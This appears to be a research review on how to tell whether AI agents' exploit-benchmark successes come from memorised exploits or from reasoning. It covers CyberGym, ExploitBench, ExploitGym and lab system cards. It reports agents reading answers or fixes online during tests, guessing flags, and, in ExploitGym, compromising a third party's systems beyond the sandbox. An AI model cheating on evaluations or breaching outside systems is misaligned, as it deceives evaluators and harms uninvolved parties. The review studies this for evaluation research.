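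Changing the wording can also change how often a model refuses to help. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 refused more than 82% of requests for exploits in early tests with simple prompts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused fewer than 10% after minor adjustments to the prompts. Testers should therefore count refusals separately, or they could mistake a change in the refusal rate for a change in memory.

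In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 17 models six combinations of information about 68 vulnerabilities. They started with the description alone, then added the CVE number. Later levels added data from the National Vulnerability Database, security advisories and related material from GitHub. They report substantial improvements from adding the database information and smaller gains after that, but do not single out any gain from the CVE number.

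Even a clear gain from the number would be hard to interpret in this study, because nobody ran the exploits. GPT-5.2 graded them out of 26 by comparing them with published exploits from Exploit-DB. Seven of the 26 points were for documentation, avoiding damage and safeguards against misuse. A model could therefore gain points without getting closer to a working attack, and might also score higher because its exploit resembled the published one.

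BountyBench, a benchmark built from 40 bug bounties, also tests agents with partial descriptions. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, agents try to detect flaws with no hint, with only the general class of weakness, or with the class and a title. Giving only the class is useful for telling memory and reasoning apart, since it narrows the search without identifying a particular published flaw. But the lab's table of ten agents and 24 tasks has results for only 28% of the combinations, which leaves few direct comparisons.

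The most extensive evidence on misleading descriptions comes from mistakes in CyberGym. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked whether each task's description, patch and program versions matched the flaw in its reference crash report. They then examined one complete run at level 1, for which they had disabled Claude Code's web tools. Claude Code, using the model GLM-5.3, passed 85.3% of the tasks.

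| Description | Tasks | Passed | Passed by triggering the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found in the task | 1,169 | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Description and patch both point to another flaw | 110 | 63.6% | 34.5% |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 | 64.3% | 42.9% |

The agent evidently did worse when the description was wrong. The group of 14 is small, but an agent with a true success rate of 90% on it would pass nine or fewer only about 1% of the time. When the description and patch both pointed elsewhere, 28 of the agent's 70 passes came from triggering a different flaw. The agent may have followed the description, though Ding and Wu say they would need to analyse its runs to confirm that.

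In 38 of the 110 tasks, the agent passed by triggering the intended flaw even though the description pointed to another one. The model may have remembered that flaw, but the agent may also have come across it while exploring the program, or the wrong description may still have led it to the right area. Running the same 110 tasks with no description would show how often the agent finds these flaws unaided.

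Ding and Wu did not plan this as an experiment, so the groups may also differ in difficulty. They relied heavily on a language model to label the tasks and to judge which flaw each input triggered, and nobody has independently checked the judgements about flaws. Their audit found that about 8% of CyberGym's descriptions are misleading or point to the wrong flaw, so results at level 1 of its ladder probably understate how much an accurate description helps. An agent at level 0 can also pass by triggering an unrelated flaw that developers happened to fix between the two versions.

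K-REPRO also has a natural example of a misleading hint. For one kernel flaw, the patch and its commit message drew attention to one type of object in memory, but the corruption affected a related type that neither mentioned. The agent pursued the wrong object and failed in every version of the experiment. A public exploit identifies the right one, so if the model had seen it in training, it didn't use that knowledge. This kind of failure is better evidence against recall than an ordinary failure, because remembering the exploit would have corrected the mistake.

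Testers could create the same situation deliberately by withholding a fact that an agent cannot work out, such as the hidden address in the alf.io attack from the GPT-4 studies. If an agent with no web access supplied that address, it would almost certainly be remembering it, unless the address was easy to guess.

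## Can recall be detected or blocked more directly?

Instead of relying on dates or descriptions, testers can change a task so that a remembered exploit no longer works, search transcripts for signs that an agent looked something up, or ask a model without tools what it remembers. A developer can also leave attack material out of the training data. Each method addresses only part of the problem. Some of the most informative tests come from ordinary software engineering and have not yet been tried on exploits.

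### Targets that change with every run

KEX-bench gives agents a new target in each run. In the tasks that involve reading kernel memory, for example, it plants random eight-byte values in memory and replaces them at every restart, and the agent must report a current one.

Jang and colleagues tested this protection on Linux by replaying two solutions that had worked before a restart, three times each after it. The checking program rejected all six attempts. The researchers did not run equivalent checks on Windows.

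Random targets therefore stop an agent from reciting a finished answer from memory or a web page, but they don't stop it from reusing a remembered method. Jang and colleagues accept that their targets "cannot rule out memorized vulnerability, write-up, or exploit knowledge".

Even this limited protection would help on Cybench, where each challenge's answer is a fixed string called a flag. GPT-5 found some of these flags in online write-ups. If each run had used a new flag, GPT-5 would at least have had to carry out the attack.

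### New flaws in real programs

Testers can go further and plant flaws that nobody has written about. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) compares several benchmarks of this kind, including ZeroDayBench, which has 22 tasks. It lists ZeroDayBench's flaws as injected into real open-source programs and classifies them using the records of the source CVEs. The flaws are therefore new to the programs that contain them but based on known flaws.

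An agent cannot have seen an exploit for the transplanted flaw, though its model may have been trained on one for the original. If the old exploit needs only small changes to work on the transplanted flaw, an agent that adapts it is still relying on recall. ZeroDayBench gives agents one of five levels of information, similar to CyberGym's four, so testers could also check how much an agent depends on hints. But it tests how well agents repair software, so its scores don't measure how well they write exploits.

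CWE-bench also tests repair, with 250 tasks in which agents must find and fix newly injected flaws in real programs without being told what or where the flaws are. Each program already had a published vulnerability, so the researchers made sure the known fix for it would not pass. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, succeeded on 67% of single attempts.

The researchers released 100 of the tasks and kept 150 private. Success rates on the two sets differed by an average of 2.7 percentage points across 11 agents. Six agents did better on the public tasks and five on the private ones, so there was little overall advantage either way.

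The small gap between the public and private tasks is useful as a baseline. It doesn't yet tell us anything about memory, because the public tasks came out with the results in November 2026 and the models had no chance to train on them. If later models do much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, they have probably learned from the published solutions, and testers can see this without knowing the models' training cutoffs. For a single model the change would have to be large, since one of the 11 agents already differs by 7.8 points between the two sets.

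### Flaws moved into altered code

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often agents reproduce the patches that developers wrote for known flaws. It compared patches for 300 SEC-bench tasks using a score that ignores comments and other superficial differences. On average, 25% of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers'. The proportion was higher for agents than for models without an agent's tools, perhaps because an agent can gather more of the surrounding code, which helps the model recall the patch.

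Some resemblance is unavoidable. If a program doesn't check the length of an input, there may be only one sensible place to add the check. To know how much of the 25% comes from memory, we would need the same figure for flaws newer than the models.

Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the same programs and altered the code around them, so that an agent could no longer paste in the historical patch unchanged. The top three agents still passed the simplest check, whether the supplied PoC stops crashing the program, on over 97% of the altered tasks. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 97.3% on the original SEC-bench. Under stricter checks, the top three solved only about half of the altered tasks, but we can't attribute that drop to agents being less able to rely on memory, because the checks changed too.

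Altering a program's code guards against recall better in tests of patching than in tests of exploitation. A patch has to fit the altered code, but an exploit acts on the program from outside, through a file, a web request or a call to the kernel. If the altered program handles that input the same way, the published exploit may still work. Benchmark builders should run the published exploit against each altered program and confirm that it fails.

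### Disguising familiar code

Disguising code can make a task harder even for an agent that doesn't remember the original. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, found a good way to deal with this. They used SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks in which agents fix real bugs in public Python projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the code near each bug without changing its behavior.

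Success fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points for the four models tested. Renaming lowered it more than any other single change. The researchers then disguised a set of tasks that were newer than all four models, and success held up. If the disguise simply made tasks harder, it should have lowered success on the new tasks too.

The design combines an ablation with a comparison across the training cutoff, so each covers a weakness in the other. However, renaming hides a project's general layout as well as any particular bug, and a model may know a famous project well without remembering the fix. If the newer tasks came from less familiar projects, renaming would have removed less of this general knowledge.

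No published study appears to have tried the full design on exploits. Renaming a program's internal functions could show whether an agent relies on recognising the flaw, but it would leave most published exploits working. To block those exploits, testers would need to change something they depend on, such as the memory layout or input format. Testers would also need to make the same kind of change to flaws newer than the model.

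### Catching agents that look up the answer

CAISI distinguishes "solution contamination", in which an agent gets hold of the answer during a test, from contamination of the training data. The two problems have different remedies.

CAISI used a language model to search its transcripts for cheating, and people then checked each successful case the model reported. Besides the Cybench cases described earlier, CAISI found that in two of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 downloaded a newer version of the software and read the bug fix. The agents had internet access because they needed to install other software. CAISI warns that its search may have missed some cases.

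All 14 models in one comparison tried to cheat by guessing a Cybench flag on at least one task, and none guessed correctly. This is weak evidence that they hadn't memorised the flags, since a model that had memorised one could have submitted it immediately, and that would have looked like a lucky guess.

The general remedies are to restrict internet access, remove later versions of the software and leftover answer files, and fix grading programs that accept the wrong solution. CAISI planned to adopt a revised CVE-Bench, whose developers had closed several loopholes. CWE-bench lets agents contact only the model they run on. None of these measures affects what a model learned in training.

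Testers can also plant information in the environment. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) introduces AcquaBench, which compares the effects of a correct planted value and a matched incorrect one. If an agent scores higher with the correct value, it is probably using what the testers planted. The method is not designed to infer what was in the training data, and success without any planted value could still come from memory or ordinary problem-solving.

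### What MobileCybench found in its transcripts

In *MobileCybench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed audit of lookup in a test of attacks. They had five agents attack 13 Android apps and counted a run as successful if the exploit broke one of the app's security rules, for example by letting one user read another's files. Of 500 runs, 124 succeeded.

| What the agent did | Successful runs |
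|---|---|
| Tried to open a web page with its browsing tool | 28 of 124 |
| Opened one successfully | 13 of 124 |
| Tried to look up a security advisory or vulnerability database | 4 of 124 |
| Named a specific CVE or advisory | 6 of 124 |

These are minimum figures because ten transcripts are missing. In 61 of the successful runs, agents had only the packaged app and a restricted connection. In 15 of those runs, agents tried to reach public source code, and the restrictions blocked every attempt.

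All four advisory lookups involved CVE-2023-49105, a flaw in the file-sharing software ownCloud that had been public since November 2023. Three of the lookups were by GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training data end in February 2026. That model could also have remembered the flaw from training, so blocking the advisory page wouldn't have shown whether it remembered the exploit or worked it out.

In another successful ownCloud run, Claude Opus 5 named the same CVE without opening an advisory. The name may well have come from memory, although the agent also had the source code and open internet access. Opus 5 also named old CVEs in two successful attacks on the reading app wallabag, but its exploits used different flaws, so remembering that a CVE exists doesn't show that the agent remembers how to exploit it.

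Zhang, Huang and colleagues say their audit "does not prove absence of pretraining memorization". Their better evidence is that the successful attacks exploited 19 distinct vulnerabilities, 18 of which were unreported until the project found them. One was in the app for Home Assistant, a home-automation system, and let any other app on the phone fake the phone owner's location. The GPT-5.5 agent that found it had read the app's source code but hadn't looked up any advisories.

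Models normally had no exploit to remember for such flaws, unless the researchers disclosed a flaw early enough for a later model to train on it. Six of the 23 new vulnerabilities they reported now have public CVE entries.

### Why a long transcript proves little

An agent that remembers an exploit still has to build it, run it on an unfamiliar machine and fix whatever goes wrong, so its transcript can be full of experiments, errors and corrections that look like reasoning.

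In the extended Windows run from KEX-bench that succeeded at call 317, Codex with GPT-5.4 had a PoC in its prompt from the start and still made at least 12 failed submissions. So an agent that remembers a PoC can take just as long.

The model's account of its search may also be incomplete. The model could open the right file because it remembers the flaw, then explain the choice as a deduction from the code.

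Testers can check whether the flag an agent submits ever appeared in the output of its tools. If a correct flag never appeared there, the agent very probably remembered it. An agent that remembers only the method will pass this check, because it will carry out the attack and see the flag appear.

Other successes are harder to interpret. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites an agent's prompts and tools after it fails, then tries again. Its tests included 200 challenges from student hacking competitions between 2017 and 2023, so models may have read solutions to many of them. On one challenge that only 4.1% of 1,096 human teams had solved, the original agent missed a clue hidden in the website's cookies and ran out of steps. By the third generation of rewrites, an agent found the clue and solved the challenge in 18 steps. The agent may have learned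 from the earlier failures, but the rewritten instructions may also have prompted the model to remember a published solution, and the sequence of steps doesn't rule that out.

The length of a search also depends on how familiar the code is. When Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised their software projects, agents took more actions, and over 80% of the extra actions were to explore the code. The disguises also made agents work harder on tasks newer than the models, where they could not have remembered the fix. More exploration therefore doesn't show that an agent has lost access to a remembered answer.

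### Asking the model what it remembers

Researchers can also take away the agent's tools and test the model's memory directly. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models a bug report and the project's name, but no code or list of files, and asked which file contained the bug. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, which scored highest on SWE-bench Verified.

| Source of the bug reports | Correct file, all reports | Correct file, reports with no file paths or import statements |
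|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| More recent reports from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Popular projects outside SWE-bench | 55% | 47% |

A model can name the right file without having memorised the bug. o3 named the right file for nearly half of the reports from outside projects even when the reports gave no path, probably because it knew the projects or could guess from the description. The evidence for memory is the gap between rows. The comparison within the same projects is the most useful because it holds general familiarity with the projects roughly constant.

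Part of that gap may come from task selection. Reviewers checked every task in SWE-bench Verified, so its reports may be clearer than most. But o3 still scored 13 points higher on the other SWE-bench tasks, which did not go through that selection, than on recent reports from the same projects. This is decent evidence that it had learned something about the older bugs in particular.

Liang and colleagues also deleted functions from files and asked models to restore them. Up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the models' answers matched the original code on SWE-bench Verified, compared with up to 18% on tasks from outside SWE-bench. In another test, the models saw only the code before each fix. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one piece of the fix word for word in 31.6% of tasks, though some fixes may be short enough to guess.

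*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) adapts these probes by matching tasks within the same project, and notes that such signals alone don't identify how the information became available. The signals also can't show that a model needed its memory, because it might be able to name the faulty file straight away and also to find it by reading the code. In that case, its success counts as reasoning under the definition used here.

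The equivalent test for exploits would give a model only a CVE number, ask for the exploit, and run whatever it wrote. No published study appears to have done this. Since the number doesn't describe the flaw, a working exploit would be very strong evidence that the model had learned the attack, or at least enough about the flaw to reconstruct it.

A failure would mean much less, because the model might remember the exploit only when it sees the vulnerable code, or it might refuse to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 25% of its MobileCybench runs and Opus 5 in 42%, even though Anthropic had approved the researchers' access for security work. A safer version of the test would ask only for the name of the faulty function. Models would probably refuse less often, but a correct answer would show knowledge of the flaw, not necessarily of an exploit. Testers would also need to include CVEs newer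 than the model to measure how often it guesses correctly.

### Do agents favour bugs that developers fixed earlier?

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) describe a test that doesn't ask about particular bugs. They took copies of 20 software projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that developers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents then searched the old copies without internet access or any record of later changes.

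All the bugs were present in the code on the same day, but the fixes became public at different times. A model is more likely to have trained on a fix from early 2025 than on one from mid-2026. If agents were remembering fixes, they should have found more of the bugs that developers fixed early. Paina and colleagues report that the agents didn't favor bugs with earlier or later fixes.

This is a cleaner comparison than sorting vulnerabilities by disclosure date because every agent searches the same version of the code. Developers also probably fix the most obvious bugs first, so agents would tend to find more of the early-fixed bugs even without any memory of them. The agents showed no such preference, which is somewhat reassuring.

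But the test is weak for models with late cutoffs. GPT-5.6 Sol's training data run to February 2026, so they could include fixes from about 14 of the 18 months. That would cover most of both the early and the late fixes, so we would expect little difference between the two groups even if the model remembered many of them. The study also included GPT-5.4, whose August 2025 cutoff divides the period much more evenly.

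The agents' findings are also evidence against recall. No more than 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug that developers had fixed. Other models checked a sample of the rest and confirmed 84% as real bugs, so the agents were mostly reporting problems with no fix to remember. However, these were ordinary bugs in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects, and models may have more to remember about well-known security flaws, which attract write-ups and public exploits.

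### Leaving attack material out of training

A developer can try to prevent recall by removing exploits before training. To limit misuse, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%.

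The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept most of its ability. This doesn't establish that about 10 points came from recall and 81 from reasoning, because Moonshot removed a whole category of material. The counterfactual definition compares models that differ only in whether they were trained on the exploits for the flaws in the test.

Material about cyberattacks also teaches general skills. A write-up of one kernel exploit explains how the kernel manages memory, how to get around a common defence and how to use a debugger. A model that has never read such material will be worse at attacking flaws nobody has written about. Under the definition used here, that part of the fall in performance is a loss of reasoning ability, so the whole fall may overstate how much the model relied on recall.

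This result could also understate the role of recall. Exploits appear in bug reports, software tests and ordinary code repositories, and a filter that looks for attack material will miss some of them. The 81% may therefore include attacks that the model still remembers.

To measure recall, a developer would have to remove every copy of the exploits for a chosen set of vulnerabilities from the training data and keep the rest of the security material. That would be a poor way to limit misuse, because the model would keep its general skill at writing exploits.

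## Have AI laboratories and government testers used these designs?

AI laboratories and government testers have used these designs only in part. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested models on flaws that became public after the models' training cutoffs, which is half of a before-and-after comparison. But none of the evaluations described below reports matched results for older and newer flaws, sorts results by whether a public exploit exists, or reruns the same flaws with a weaker description. Laboratories have mostly addressed the possibility that models remember exploits by using private challenges and having models look for undiscovered flaws.

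### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has published an unusually clear case of recall. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the agent gets a short description and the patch but no proof of concept (PoC). It earns credit for up to 16 capabilities, the highest of which is running code of its own choosing. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and combined the results, so to get a full score, Astra must have run code of its choosing at least once for every flaw.

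OpenAI warns that contamination may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for CVE-2023-6702 but failed to build a working exploit. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, CVE-2024-0517, sketched an exploit technique from it, and used that technique to achieve code execution. Nobody had told Astra about the second flaw, but it didn't have to find the flaw because it remembered it.

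This case shows a weakness in sorting tasks by date. An old version of a program contains the flaw named in the task and every other flaw that developers had not yet fixed, and a model may remember any of them. To rule out recall, testers need a version recent enough that developers have fixed every flaw that could have appeared in the model's training data.

OpenAI doesn't say how often this happened. The example proves that recall can produce a success on ExploitBench, but not that it explains much of the 100%.

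OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then built a second set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws from June to August 2026, "due to contamination concerns". All were disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on this set and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. On the original ExploitBench, they scored 100% and 78.5%.

Astra's scores of 100% and 39% probably measure different things, so memory may not explain the fall from one to the other. The ExploitBench score gives partial credit and combines five attempts. OpenAI describes the results on the new set as rates of code execution. The 39.0% can't be the share of flaws that Astra exploited at least once, because 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, which isn't a whole number. It is more likely an average over repeated attempts. If Astra had a 39% chance on every attempt at every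 new flaw, it would exploit about 92% of them at least once in five attempts, and most of the fall would disappear. But if it always succeeded on some flaws and never on others, the fall would be nearly as large as it looks.

OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many of the 20 flaws Astra exploited at least once in five attempts. Because the model exploited all 41 older ones, 17 or fewer would be a statistically significant drop (p = 0.03 by Fisher's exact test). Even a significant drop might only mean that recent versions of V8 are harder to attack.

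The new set is more useful for comparing the two models. Sol's training data end in February 2026, so neither model should have had exploits for these flaws to remember. Astra's rate was still more than three times Sol's, and better memory of these flaws can't explain that improvement. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test, which it could neither have remembered nor looked up. For the 20 disclosed flaws, lookup is harder to rule out because OpenAI doesn't say in its account of the test whether the agents had internet access.

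### CVE-Bench in OpenAI's earlier testing

For previous models, OpenAI used CVE-Bench, the set of 40 critical web vulnerabilities described earlier. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) explains the set-up. OpenAI ran only 34 of the tasks because it had trouble adapting the other six to its infrastructure. It chose the zero-day prompt and withheld the application's source code, so the agent had to probe the website from outside. It ran each task three times and reported the success rate per attempt. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than earlier models.

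OpenAI reports only the zero-day results. Running the one-day prompt too would have shown how much the description helped. As explained earlier, an agent that succeeds without a description may still be relying on memory.

Splitting the vulnerabilities at the training cutoff was no longer possible, because they all date from more than a year before the cutoff of GPT-5.4, the predecessor of GPT-5.5.

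By September, OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them.

### What does ExploitBench vary?

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, tested nine models on the 41 V8 flaws. Each model had three runs per flaw and up to 300 turns per run, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley left V8's usual defences on, including a sandbox meant to confine an attacker who has corrupted the engine's memory. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws in the basic set-up. GPT-5.5 achieved it on one, and only when it ran in OpenAI's own agent, Codex. The other seven models did not achieve code execution on any of the flaws.

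The experiment's three arms vary the software around the model. One is the basic set-up, one adds reminders to keep working, and one uses the developer's own agent, which the researchers tried only with GPT-5.5. With reminders, the number of flaws for which GPT-5.5 built at least one attack primitive inside V8 rose from 13 to 22, while the number for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. Every arm supplied the same description and patch, so these differences don't measure how much the models depend on either one.

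Lee and Brumley tried to discourage recall by telling the model in its prompt that it has no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and should "work ONLY from what the tools return". But a model can't delete what it has learned on request, and the same prompt includes the flaw's identifier, usually a CVE number, which is an obvious cue for recall. If OpenAI kept this instruction in its own tests, it didn't stop Astra from recalling CVE-2024-0517.

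Lee and Brumley also discuss whether they observed memorisation. The grading program runs each exploit three times with different memory layouts, so an exploit that contains a fixed address copied from a write-up should fail. An audit of the basic set-up found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, none of which earned credit for them. This is weak evidence about copying, because many of those addresses may have been guesses. Their example, 0x12345678, looks like a placeholder rather than an address from a real exploit.

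Changing the target blocks a remembered answer but not a remembered method, as in KEX-bench. Lee and Brumley say they haven't proved that there was no memorisation. In the transcripts, they saw agents use general techniques for attacking a class of flaw, which counts as reasoning here.

### Mythos Preview did better on older V8 flaws

ExploitBench's results can be split by year, although Lee and Brumley didn't do so. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, list the flaws on which Mythos Preview achieved code execution, either in the basic set-up or with reminders. There are 21 in total. Sorting the list by the year in each CVE number gives these results:

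| Year in CVE number | Flaws | Code execution |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 or 2024 | 19 | 14 (74%) |
| 2025 or 2026 | 16 | 4 (25%) |
| No CVE number | 6 | 3 (50%) |

The gap between the older and newer CVEs is 49 percentage points, much larger than any gap in the cutoff comparisons discussed earlier. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.007, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Recall could produce this pattern, because researchers have had more time to publish exploits for the older flaws. But the older and newer flaws are not divided at the training cutoff. Anthropic says that none of the models in its May 2026 comparison, which included Mythos Preview, had a cutoff later than 1 January 2026, so many of the 2025 flaws may also have been in Mythos Preview's training data. V8's defences may also have improved between the older and newer versions, and the mix of flaw types may have changed. Either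 change could help explain the pattern, so the result is a good reason to run a proper comparison but can't replace one.

Three of the flaws have 2026 CVE numbers, and Mythos Preview achieved code execution through one of them, CVE-2026-2649. The model had the patch, but its training data probably did not include an exploit for that flaw.

### What does ExploitGym vary?

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 898 tasks, of which 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 V8 and 193 the Linux kernel. The team includes researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and its first author also led CyberGym. The agent gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn them into an exploit that runs code without permission. To prove success, it must retrieve a secret value that changes from run to run. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded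 on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 12.

The researchers first ran every task with the target's standard defences off, then repeated the successful ones with the defences on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. This helps judge how well those defences work, but it doesn't separate recall from reasoning, because extra defences make the task harder whether the agent remembers an exploit or works it out.

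ExploitGym could support a much more relevant experiment, because testers can include or withhold the description, the triggering input and the patch independently. Wang and colleagues withheld the patch by default and report no results for any other combination.

Wang and colleagues discuss contamination only briefly. They don't have a working exploit for every task, and argue that contamination is less of a concern because complete solutions are not widely available. This argument is reasonable for flaws found by automated testing, but less so for the kernel tasks based on Google's KernelCTF programme. The researchers reduced KernelCTF's published exploits to simple triggers before giving them to the agents, but the originals are still online.

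The other kernel tasks come from syzbot, an automated bug finder whose reports include a program that triggers the flaw but no full exploit. Researchers could therefore use the source of each kernel task in ExploitGym to sort the flaws by exploit availability, but Wang and colleagues report only one total for the kernel. The earlier caution about comparing unlike groups would apply, because some of the syzbot flaws may be impossible to exploit.

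The researchers do mention a similar difference in V8, where agents succeeded more often on flaws reported by people than on flaws found by automated testing. They attribute this to severity, since people tend to report flaws with a clear security impact. People may also write more about such flaws, so recall could also explain the result.

Another safeguard is an AI judge that reads each successful run and is supposed to reject shortcuts, including "reproducing a known public exploit". To test the judges, two of the researchers labelled a sample of runs themselves. The verdicts from OpenAI's Codex matched their labels on all 58 usable runs, and those from Claude Code matched on 56. But the researchers had labelled whether the exploit used the intended flaw, not whether the model had copied a published attack, so the high agreement doesn't show that the judges can recognise recall.

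In many runs, the agent used a flaw other than the intended one. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks, 69 more than its official total, and GPT-5.5 did so in 210, 90 more than its total. Wang and colleagues say the agents usually found a more powerful flaw while studying the intended one. They call this independent discovery but acknowledge that agents may already know about flaws in old software. Astra's use of CVE-2024-0517 is an example of such prior knowledge, so some of these apparent discoveries may have been memories.

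Their best evidence against recall is one detailed case. Google's automated testing reported a V8 flaw in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's training cutoff. The agent received a five-line trigger that crashed only a special debugging version of V8, and turned it into code execution on the normal version. The defences were off, and GPT-5.4 failed when the researchers turned them on. Still, the model did a great deal of exploit development on a flaw it had very probably never read about.

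The agents also could not easily look up exploits during a run, because the researchers blocked nearly all internet access except software downloads. Such restrictions can fail. OpenAI disclosed that agents running ExploitGym had compromised a third party's systems in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For Astra, OpenAI used an updated 869-task version of the benchmark that keeps agents offline throughout each run.

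### Anthropic's smart-contract test

In May 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which includes SCONE-bench results for 12 smart contracts whose real-world exploits became public after 1 January 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff of the models tested. Smart contracts are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money. In SCONE-bench, an agent must find a flaw in a contract and steal its funds in a simulation.

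Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 flaws, with up to eight attempts at each. This is strong evidence of reasoning, because the agent had to find the flaws as well as exploit them, and exploits for them should not have been in its training data. The sample is small, but 12 successes out of 12 would be unlikely if the true success rate were much below 75%.

Cheng and colleagues don't give matching results for older contracts, so we can't tell whether memory would have raised the success rate. Mythos Preview exploited every newer contract, so memory couldn't have raised its success rate on older contracts of similar difficulty. The weaker models would be better for comparing results on older and newer contracts.

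Their main measure, the total simulated money stolen, is also awkward for studying recall because one contract holding a lot of money can dominate it. Mythos Preview's total was $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model's. A before-and-after comparison would need the number of contracts exploited.

Cheng and colleagues also discuss Mythos Preview's attack on CVE-2023-6702, the V8 flaw that Astra failed to exploit before it recalled a different flaw. Public exploits for CVE-2023-6702 worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote *ExploitBench*, had privately discussed Mythos Preview's approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. According to Lee, no public source described it.

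Mythos Preview evidently went beyond the published attacks on the old flaw. It may still have learned something from one of them, such as how to begin, and nobody can say whether it would have succeeded without that. The other model gave up on the same flaw and used a different one that it remembered. A vulnerability's age is therefore weak evidence of how a model succeeded in any particular case.

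### Government testers and Irregular

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both tested GPT-5.5 before its release, and OpenAI's system card summarises their findings. CAISI found that the model outperformed earlier GPT models on hacking challenges and on a benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities. The summary doesn't mention dates, public exploits or changes to the information that agents received.

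UK AISI reported a pass@5 of 90.5% on its expert-level tasks, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. Those percentages match 19 and 15 successes out of 21. With so few tasks, splitting them by date could reveal only a very large effect, as in the first GPT-4 study.

UK AISI also tests agents on simulated company networks, which it builds around common weaknesses such as unpatched software and reused passwords. In one of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Remembering a known exploit would help with some steps, so a success on these networks is not by itself evidence that the agent worked out an exploit. This isn't necessarily a flaw in the test, because real attackers can use known exploits too.

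Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, has a benchmark called FrontierCyber in which agents attack current software and hardware with no planted flaws and no predefined route to success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges.

The table lists what each evaluation reports, newest first. It covers only the documents named here, and the same organisations may have done other analyses.

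| Evaluation | Split by training cutoff? | Split by public exploit? | Description varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Separate set of 20 newer flaws, with no matched older group | Not reported | Not reported |
| Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cheng and colleagues, SCONE-bench | Newer group only (12 contracts) | Not reported | Not reported |
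| Lee and Brumley, ExploitBench | Not reported | Not reported | No, all arms include the description and patch |
| Wang and colleagues, ExploitGym | One newer case described | Not reported | Possible, but no results reported |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 on CVE-Bench | Not reported | Not reported | No, zero-day prompt only |
| CAISI, GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's summary | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
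| UK AISI, GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's summary | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Google's models appear in this evidence only through ExploitBench and ExploitGym, neither of which splits Gemini's results by date or by public exploit.

### Do private challenges make recall tests unnecessary?

A model can't remember an exploit that has never existed, so new challenges and unknown flaws appeal to testers, who can use them without knowing exactly what was in the training data. Searching for unknown flaws also reduces the risk that an agent will look up the answer during the test, because no web page contains it.

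The results leave little doubt that current models can work out exploits. In OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, agents try to break into 22 pieces of software resembling those in OpenAI's own systems, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and Sol on one. In a separate exercise, experts gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack and were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra built a working browser attack in 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

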